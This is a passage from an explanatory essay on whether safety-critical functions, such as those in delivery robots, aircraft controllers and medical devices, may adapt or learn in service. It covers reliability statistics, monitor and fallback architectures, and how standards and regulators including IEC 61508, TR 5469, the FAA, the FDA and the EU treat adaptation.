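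A change does not make the old evidence worthless, though. Suppose a function has a failure rate of 1 in 10 million hours, and an update has a 1-in-1,000 chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours. On average, the update adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one failure in a million hours, which is ten times the original rate. But such a serious fault would soon cause a failure, so about 2,300 failure-free hours are enough to reduce the added risk to the original rate.

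That is far less than 30 million hours, but the calculation depends on knowing that only 1 update in 1,000 is bad. Under a formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods, the probability that the next attempt succeeds after *n* successes in a row is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 good updates, the chance that the next one is bad is still 1 in 22. Reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000 takes 998 good updates, and someone has to show that each of them met the target, which is the original problem.

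Subtler faults also take much longer to rule out. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Five such faults in an update would be enough to exceed a limit of 1 failure in 10 million hours, and no practical test would find them.

A fleet of ten thousand units running constantly would shorten the wait, completing 30 million hours in about four months. But the units would be in service, so the public would be exposed to a risk that nobody had yet measured, and the function could not change until the hours were complete. If it updated itself every five hours, as often as Cursor's Composer can, six million copies would have to run at once to finish before the next update.

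### What freezing does not solve

The same arithmetic applies to software that never changes. Testing a frozen neural network for 10,000 hours cannot show that it fails less than once in 10 million hours, so freezing a complicated function is not enough. The function must also be simple enough for engineers to establish its safety by other means, as they can for a brake that only has to stop a robot within a known distance.

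Littlewood and Strigini were cautious even about proofs, because a proof can contain mistakes and applies to a formal description of a product rather than the product itself. They thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem for which proofs did so. Freezing a function at least means that a checked proof continues to apply and each further hour of service adds to the same record.

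The premise about rare failures is also weaker for functions that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing could show that a system with only one input a month meets their one-in-a-billion target, if each test took a tenth of a second. They add that systems this slow are not usually real-time systems. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though it is unlikely to be practical in every case.

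The heater's cut-off may be another case. If it has to work 999 times out of 1,000, about 3,000 successful trials in a row would show this with 95% confidence, provided the trials resemble real overheating. At one minute each, they would take 50 hours, and an engineer could repeat them after every change. The rarity of failures is therefore no reason to forbid this cut-off from adapting. A better reason is that adapting would bring no benefit, because the cut-off's limit is fixed at 90 °C.

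### No time to revert

The X-15 began to break up 17 seconds after its adaptive controller started the final oscillation. A monitor can often gain time by acting earlier, which is why the delivery robot's monitor transfers control while the robot still has room to brake. Acting earlier requires a wider safety margin and slows the work.

Acting earlier does not help if a single irreversible output causes the harm. If an airbag inflates at the wrong moment, the damage is done before a monitor detects the mistake. To prevent this, the monitor would have to check the decision within milliseconds, before the airbag fired, and it would need an independent way to detect a crash.

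The last protective function in a system has a similar problem, even if events happen more slowly. Suppose the heater's cut-off could adjust its own threshold and, after several false alarms, learned to act at 95 °C instead of 90 °C. In Diemert and Weber's example, the hazard occurs when the outflowing water stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds. To catch the bad threshold in service, a monitor would have to detect water above 90 °C and stop the heater within two seconds, which would make the monitor the real cut-off.

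Many adaptations leave time to revert. If the robot learns to take longer routes, nobody gets hurt while the maker collects the evidence. The premise about time therefore applies only to functions that can cause serious harm before another part of the system can prevent it.

### One part that stays the same

If an adaptive cut-off needs a monitor, and that monitor also adapts, something else has to judge the monitor's changes. Any further adaptive monitor would need the same check. The system therefore needs a standard that it cannot alter. Without one, a series of small changes could move both its behaviour and the limits on that behaviour arbitrarily far from where they started.

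This is the least doubtful of the four premises, but the unchanging part can be as small as one limit and the mechanism that enforces it. The monitor can still learn which signals to examine. The standard can also be the judgment of a person who approves each change, if the system can safely wait for an answer.

Engineers can still replace the fixed part with a new version they have verified. The Safety Critical Systems Club is mainly concerned with online learning and with quick updates, such as nightly ones that receive a reduced set of tests. Its objectives for adaptation are much less relevant if every release goes through the full engineering process. "Does not adapt" can therefore mean that a function cannot change itself between releases.

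### When the world changes

A fixed function can also become dangerous when its surroundings change. Diemert and Weber imagine a city that paints the edges of some pavements bright red to mark no-stopping zones. A delivery robot with a fixed kerb detector might no longer recognise where the pavement ends. The detector's good record would be little evidence that it is safe there, because that record comes from streets with unpainted kerbs.

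*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, treats this as a general problem. Many machines work in what it calls an open world, where they meet new kinds of objects even within the setting they were designed for. The report finds that these machines need an "outer loop", in which they detect something new and are then retrained on newly collected data to handle it.

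This is a good reason not to freeze a function for ever, but a weaker reason to let it retrain itself, because engineers can collect pictures of red kerbs, retrain the detector and verify the new version before any robot uses it. One reason for this caution is the same report's finding that machine-learning components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical use, partly because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events. A detector that retrained itself on its latest trips could also forget rare sights such as tram lines.

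Until the new version arrives, the robot can stay safe by stopping or avoiding the affected streets, but only if it can tell that the kerbs are unfamiliar. The National Academies warn that novelty detection is never perfect, because a network learns only the features it needed in training and a new object may differ in some other way. Waiting for engineers is therefore a compromise. If verification takes three months, the fleet loses deliveries on red-kerbed streets for that time, and any robot that fails to detect the paint is in danger throughout.

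### A damaged aircraft

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for a verified update. In July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, lost all its aerodynamic controls, and the crew had to steer with engine thrust alone. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) recounts that NASA later flew an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, with a system that let pilots use their normal controls and translated their inputs into differences in thrust between the engines.

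In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with an adaptive system called the Intelligent Flight Control System. According to Ladkin, the system was meant to let the pilot fly with normal control inputs even if some control surfaces no longer worked, for instance after battle damage, and to improve certain manoeuvres beyond what a pilot could achieve with standard controls. It did this by interpreting what the pilot wanted and using a different combination of control surfaces and engine thrust.

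The F-15's design combined an adaptive neural network with an inversion controller, which uses a model of the aircraft to work backwards from the desired response to the command that should produce it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model assumes each degree of tail movement changes the pitch rate by 2 degrees per second every second. If the pilot's input calls for a change of 4, the controller commands 2 degrees of tail movement. If damage halves the tail's effect, the same command produces a change of only 2. The network can learn from the shortfall and double the command, which restores the response as long as the tail can still move that far. But if the network learns the wrong correction, it can make a controllable aircraft uncontrollable.

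Damage weakens the evidence for a fixed controller too, because it may have been tested only on an intact aircraft. Neither controller then has good evidence behind it, and the adaptive one may well be better. But aircraft are undamaged on nearly all flights. Suppose severe damage occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and adaptation raises the chance of surviving it from 20% to 60%. Adaptation then saves an average of 0.4 aircraft in those 10 million hours. If the adaptive controller also runs on healthy aircraft and causes a crash once in a million hours, it causes ten crashes over the same period. Requiring a fixed detector to confirm the damage before the adaptive controller can act would prevent most of those crashes, provided that the detector rarely mistakes a healthy aircraft for a damaged one.

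A flight control system can handle some kinds of damage without learning in flight. For example, engineers can foresee the loss of all control surfaces, so they can prepare and test a mode for it in advance. Adaptation is easier to justify for damage that nobody foresaw.

The F-15 programme shows why adaptation is needed, but it is not evidence of the reliability that an airliner requires. The research aircraft had pilots on board and flew over sparsely populated desert. Nguyen and Jacklin, quoted by Ladkin, reported in 2010 that engineers tested neural adaptive controllers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer simulates many flights under randomly chosen conditions. A million simulated flights without a crash would show with 95% confidence that the controller crashes on fewer than 3 flights in a million, but only if the real aircraft behaves like the simulated one. That is hard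 to guarantee for the unexpected damage that justifies adaptation.

### Adaptive AI inside a fixed architecture

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, accept the 1993 argument that testing alone cannot give enough assurance. They argue that designers should keep the AI's failures from becoming dangerous, so that nobody has to prove the AI itself safe. They do not conclude that AI should stay out of safety-critical systems or stop learning. An architecture that treats the AI as a black box works the same way whether or not the AI continues to learn.

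Their preferred design starts with a plant that already has a proven controller and an independent safety function, such as an emergency shutdown. Engineers add a learning controller and a monitor. In every control cycle, the monitor checks the plant's state and selects whether the learning controller or the proven one acts next. The shutdown system stays unchanged, and engineers have to show in the new safety argument that neither the learning controller nor the monitor can interfere with it. In Diemert and Weber's classification, this is a Type 0 adaptation.

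The monitor's job in this design is to return control to the old controller before the AI causes an unnecessary shutdown. Winther and Fredriksen regard this as a matter of reliability rather than safety, but it also affects safety, because a safety function that has to act more often has more chances to fail. Suppose the shutdown system fails on 1 in 1,000 occasions. If the old controller needs it once every ten years, there will be one accident on average every 10,000 years. If the learning controller needs it every week, there will be one about every 19 years, even though the shutdown system is unchanged. The safety case therefore needs a limit on how often the AI may trigger a shutdown, and the monitor enforces that limit.

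If the plant has no independent safety function, the monitor and the old controller must together keep it safe, much as in the Simplex architecture. Winther and Fredriksen then ask for evidence that the monitor will transfer control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old controller can keep the plant safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old controller to fail. They consider this workable in many situations, depending on how quickly the process can change.

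In their example of a car, AI can run adaptive cruise control and warn of vehicles in the driver's blind spot, because a separate collision-avoidance function protects people. They suggest that this function could use simple rules and either radar or lidar, which measures distance with a laser. Lane keeping could follow a cable buried in the road.

A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows why a separate function is attractive. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. According to Ladkin, the car had detected an obstacle, but its classification of that obstacle kept changing during the last five seconds. Uber's system, which was in use instead of Volvo's built-in automatic braking, did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. A rule that brakes for any solid object ahead would not have depended on that classification.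 However, Volvo's system might not have prevented the death, and a rule that simple may also brake hard for a drifting plastic bag.

Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving, and that designers can easily end up using it for safety functions. If they cannot obtain enough assurance for the AI, the project is stuck. Diemert and Weber would probably choose an independent monitor for a real water heater, but they too see a possible exception in the parcel robot, where such a monitor may be infeasible or may itself have to adapt.

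### The claim that survives

The argument supports limiting adaptation only in those safety-critical functions whose failure could cause serious harm before anything else could prevent it. Such a function should not change itself in service beyond the behaviours that engineers have already shown to be safe, and it should be simple enough for them to show this. Engineers can still replace it through a full release. A damaged aircraft is a reasonable exception, because an unproven controller may be better than a fixed one that can no longer keep the aircraft in the air.

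Under this rule, the delivery robot may learn which routes to take, how fast to drive and how to pass a café table. Its braking rule, its 20-centimetre limit at the kerb and the switch that enforces them stay fixed between releases.

The kerb detector is harder to classify. It should not retrain itself, because the brake depends on it, but a simple program may not recognise enough kinds of kerb to replace it. The maker could freeze the learned detector and add a downward-facing distance sensor that stops the robot at any sudden drop, whether the kerb is red or grey. The sensor would not detect the edge of the road where the pavement slopes down to meet it, as it does at many crossings. There the robot would depend on the frozen network, whose rarest failures nobody has measured.

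## What do standards and regulators allow?

The delivery robot's maker must follow any laws that cover it when deciding which functions may adapt. A standard is mandatory only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, though a company that departs from one may have to defend that decision after an accident. Guidance, such as the Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives for adaptation, is voluntary.

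### IEC 61508 and "not recommended"

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL). A function that seldom has to act must fail fewer than 1 in 10 times when needed at SIL 1, 1 in 100 at SIL 2, 1 in 1,000 at SIL 3 and 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4.

Part 3 of the standard covers software and rates design techniques for each level. Two of these techniques, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "Dynamic reconfiguration", relate to adaptation. In the current edition, from 2010, both are rated neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. If the water heater's cut-off has to work 999 times out of 1,000, it is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, where both techniques are "not recommended".

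In IEC 61508, "not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Lundteigen's university course text, *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, explains that the standard strongly advises against a technique with this label and that anyone who still uses it should justify the decision.

Engineers disagree about how much the first entry covers. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, applies it to AI in general. Lundteigen goes further and concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI at all. The entry's title supports a narrower reading, that it covers only software that corrects faults and not, for example, a neural network that detects kerbs. Analog Devices also quotes a favourable remark from Part 7 of the standard, which describes each technique, that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system".

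Even under the narrow reading, designers have less freedom than it seems, because the rest of the standard still applies. Lundteigen lists properties that safety software should have, including a correct specification, simplicity and predictable behaviour. All three are hard to achieve with a neural network, because its specification is implicit in its training data and nobody can review its weights as they would review code. These properties are a better argument against a learned safety function than the entry on fault correction is.

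The second entry, dynamic reconfiguration, matters more for a system that changes itself. The term originally meant moving software onto whatever hardware still works after a fault. A newer document, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, reproduced unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), extends the idea to learning. It gives an individual robot's learning as an example, because the robot changes its own weights, and contrasts this with regular updates that people manage through a process. On that view, a robot that retrains itself falls under the "not recommended" rating, while a maker who retrains the same network and releases it follows the standard's ordinary modification procedure, which requires an impact analysis and new verification of the affected software.

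Both entries are under review for the next edition. Until then, engineers who want to use AI in a safety function have to justify it themselves. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, says there is a gap between AI methods and the methods that conventional safety standards recommend, and that engineers should fill it with alternative safety arguments. It adds that following its advice may not be enough to comply with the law.

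### Where TR 5469 leaves room for learning

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It classifies AI by its role and includes an example table showing when the AI may learn during use.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | May it learn during use? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety system, making decisions or supporting them | No |
| B | Helps engineers to develop the safety system | No |
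| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because designers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour | Yes |

Level C is stricter than it looks. TR 5469's example is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The learning controller in Winther and Fredriksen's preferred design can do this, since it may cause more emergency shutdowns than the old controller. The delivery robot's driving policy can too, since it affects how often the fixed brake has to act. Diemert and Weber would class both as adaptations that do not interfere with safety, but the table allows the controller and the policy to learn only before release. A designer could argue for Level D by adding a monitor that caps the number of shutdowns, as Winther and Fredriksen do, but would have to show that the cap works.

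The report also divides AI by how well engineers can assure its safety. Class I meets existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, such as additional testing. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Most deep neural networks fall into Class II or III, even if the software library that runs them belongs to Class I.

TR 5469 offers more guidance on fallbacks than IEC 61508. It describes a monitor that switches to a backup without AI when the AI's output becomes unsafe. The backup can be another controller or switching off the power. For moving machines, the report adds the Simplex condition that the backup must still be able to reach a safe state. If the monitor uses AI, the designers have to justify its independence from the system it checks. For models that people update, the report suggests planning the updates from the start of the design, with a protocol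 for changes and a way to recognise a failed update.

### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 assumes a picture of AI that does not fit adaptive control. In that picture, an AI system consists of a model, which contains the knowledge, and an algorithm, which is conventional software that queries the model and produces something like a prediction. A program that identifies tumours fits this picture well, because the learned part recognises the tumour and engineers can check the surrounding code by existing methods.

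In an adaptive flight controller like the one NASA tested on its F-15, the model describes the present state of the aircraft and its surroundings. The controller, which contains the neural network, uses this description to command the control surfaces. So the learned part is where TR 5469 expects conventional software, and it directly affects safety. Ladkin concludes that electrotechnical standards have not adequately dealt with the safety of adaptive controllers and that TR 5469 does not change this. He adds that any protective function must be placed between the controller and the actuators.

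His objection to the report's description of AI is sound, although he examined only one kind of output, predictions, and the report allows for others. The objection does less to weaken the advice on fallbacks, because a backup controller and a monitor can protect an aircraft wherever the neural network is placed, provided that the monitor can block the network's commands.

Ladkin also warns against dismissing TR 5469 just because it is informative. Courts and other organisations tend to treat such documents as evidence of good professional practice, whether or not they contain formal requirements.

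A successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect against AI. Part 3, which will contain examples, was a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

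### Railways

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, also contains a table of techniques, with an entry for artificial intelligence and machine learning. The standard neither recommends nor discourages them for software of "Basic Integrity", the grade below SIL 1.

A draft amendment of April 2026 clarifies this entry without relaxing it. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, which contains part of the draft, standards for AI in safety-critical work are too immature to justify less restrictive provisions. The draft lists four problems that people cannot confidently solve with techniques that exist or are in development: incomplete training data, software whose structure nobody can analyse, uncertainty about whether a network has learned the right function, and deliberately misleading inputs. National committees could comment until 26 June 2026, and publication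 is planned for April 2027.

The amendment mainly clarifies that the table covers software that runs on the railway, not the tools developers use to write or test it. An AI coding assistant is therefore outside the table, but its output still has to meet the usual requirements. The amendment also covers a change that engineers might overlook, which is that a cloud-based tool can adapt during a project because its supplier updates the model. Developers should then record the model's version and consider keeping a local copy, so that they can reproduce earlier results. This precaution is much the same as storing a baseline for the train.

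### Aviation

Aircraft makers normally follow a document called DO-178C to show that their software is safe. It lists more objectives for software whose failure would have more serious consequences. American regulators accept it as one way to comply with the law, so a manufacturer may propose another way but has to persuade them that it works.

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) examines whether adaptive software can meet these objectives. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the study, but it does not represent the agency's policy. Safety assurance assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation, which is difficult if a system learns in flight.

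The researchers found that the question was extremely difficult to answer for adaptive systems in general, because these systems adapt in so many ways, but that it could be answered for a particular system. They worked out how adaptation in one example controller affected each objective in DO-178C. They also proposed objectives for the whole system, since some of the necessary evidence concerns how the aircraft behaves rather than how the code was written.

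The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same between releases, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation and would need continuing assurance while in service. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods. It does not forbid learning AI, but it also does not give manufacturers a way to have it approved.

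The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explicitly limits its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. The paper also asks for records that allow people to monitor the system's safety in service. In November 2025 the agency proposed a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, starting a move from guidance to formal rules. A manufacturer with a controller that learns in flight therefore has no ready-made European route to approval, although leaving such controllers out of the guidance does not prohibit them.

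### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without seeking a new authorisation for each one.

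The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks manufacturers to describe the intended changes, explain how they will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The plans can cover automatic changes as well as updates that people install.

Suppose a program finds 90% of strokes on brain scans, and its maker wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. The plan could allow retraining on images from those scanners, provided that each version passes a test on images kept out of training. The size of the test matters as much as the pass mark. If a version finds 90% of the strokes in a test with about 600 of them, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is above 88%. With 60 strokes, we could be equally confident only that the rate is above roughly 84%. Using the program to detect tumours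 would be outside the plan and would need a new submission.

The guidance does not bind manufacturers, but the law behind it does. That law lets the FDA require a manufacturer to give notice if a device does not work as intended under its plan. In October 2023, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles saying that a plan should include ways to detect changes that miss their performance criteria, and to stop or reverse them. These resemble the monitor and switch of a fallback, although the principles let the manufacturer choose the baseline.

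### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 permits high-risk AI systems to continue learning after sale, but their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Töpfer's drones had a similar feedback loop, although bias was not the problem.

High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This exemption is much like the FDA's plans, except that providers can carry out many of the assessments themselves, so a regulator may not review the limits on these changes beforehand.

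The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and correct, withdraw, disable or recall any that do not comply. Where appropriate, people overseeing a system must be able to intervene or stop it in a safe state. The Act suggests a backup plan as only one way to make a system robust, so a provider may be able to comply without keeping an earlier version.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in road traffic and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own European safety laws, such as lifts.

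### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies earlier, from 20 January 2027, and deals with learning more directly than most other rules. Manufacturers must set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. If the delivery robot counts as machinery, the regulation would let it learn new routes but not a new braking distance that could cause a collision.

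The Regulation also requires autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe. Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep those data available for a year. If a safety component has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, an independent body must assess it, so the manufacturer cannot certify it alone.

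The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and this has led to a dispute over whether the term covers frozen models. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it covers any system whose behaviour comes from machine learning, even if its parameters never change after release. It says such systems are unpredictable because of how they learned, whether or not they are still learning. The argument has some force because freezing a neural network does not reveal its rare failures, and under a narrower reading, a frozen network that stops a press when it detects a hand could avoid independent assessment.

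A frozen network is not "self-evolving" in the ordinary sense, because its developers changed it before release and it has stayed the same since. If lawmakers had wanted to include every product of machine learning, they could have left out "self-evolving" and kept only the reference to machine learning. Intertek cites expert interpretations for its broader reading without naming the experts, and it benefits commercially from that reading because it sells assessments of AI systems. The narrower reading fits the text better, but a manufacturer that relies on it, for example for the robot's frozen kerb detector, risks having to arrange an independent assessment late in a project.

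### Excluding adaptation or approving its limits

The table sets these rules side by side.

| Regime | Does it bind? | Adaptation during use | Monitoring and reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 (2010) | If a law, regulator or contract requires it | Discouraged from SIL 2, if learning counts as dynamic reconfiguration | Lists monitors and recovery to an earlier state among its techniques |
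| TR 5469 (2024) | No | Only where it cannot affect a safety function | Describes backups, monitors and checks for failed updates |
| EN 50716, with 2026 draft | If a law, regulator or contract requires it; the draft is not yet in force | No separate rule for learning in use; restrictive towards AI in safety functions | Asks for records of changing tools and suggests local copies |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | No | Treated as a separate problem from learned AI | Continuing assurance for AI that learns in service |
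| European aviation concept paper (2024) | No | Outside its scope | Records for monitoring safety in service |
| FDA change plans | The law does; the guidance does not | Permitted within an authorised plan | Principles call for stopping or reversing failed changes |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Permitted; changes planned in advance need no new assessment | Requires monitoring and correction; a backup is optional |
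| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from January 2027 | Permitted unless it could make a safety function hazardous | Requires that people can correct the machine at all times |

Industrial and aviation engineers mostly keep adaptation out of safety functions, while the FDA and EU lawmakers allow it if its limits are set in advance. The approaches differ partly because a doctor can question a program's reading of a scan, while a flight controller's command moves a control surface within milliseconds, before anyone can question it.

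The regimes also differ less than they appear to in the table. If the delivery robot's maker retrains the driving policy each month, tests it and releases it, all of them treat the result as a new version, though the evidence they require varies. They differ more when the robot installs the new weights itself. Under TR 5469's example table, it may do so only if the policy cannot affect a safety function. Under the AI Act, a robot that counts as high-risk may do so without a new assessment if the maker documented the change in advance.

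Both approaches can go wrong. A strict exclusion could stop the water heater from switching among ten sets of gains that engineers have already proved safe, which would slow heating without improving safety. Approval in advance depends on well-chosen limits. For example, a plan that set limits only on the robot's overall rescue rate could accept a policy that does worse than the old one on ice.
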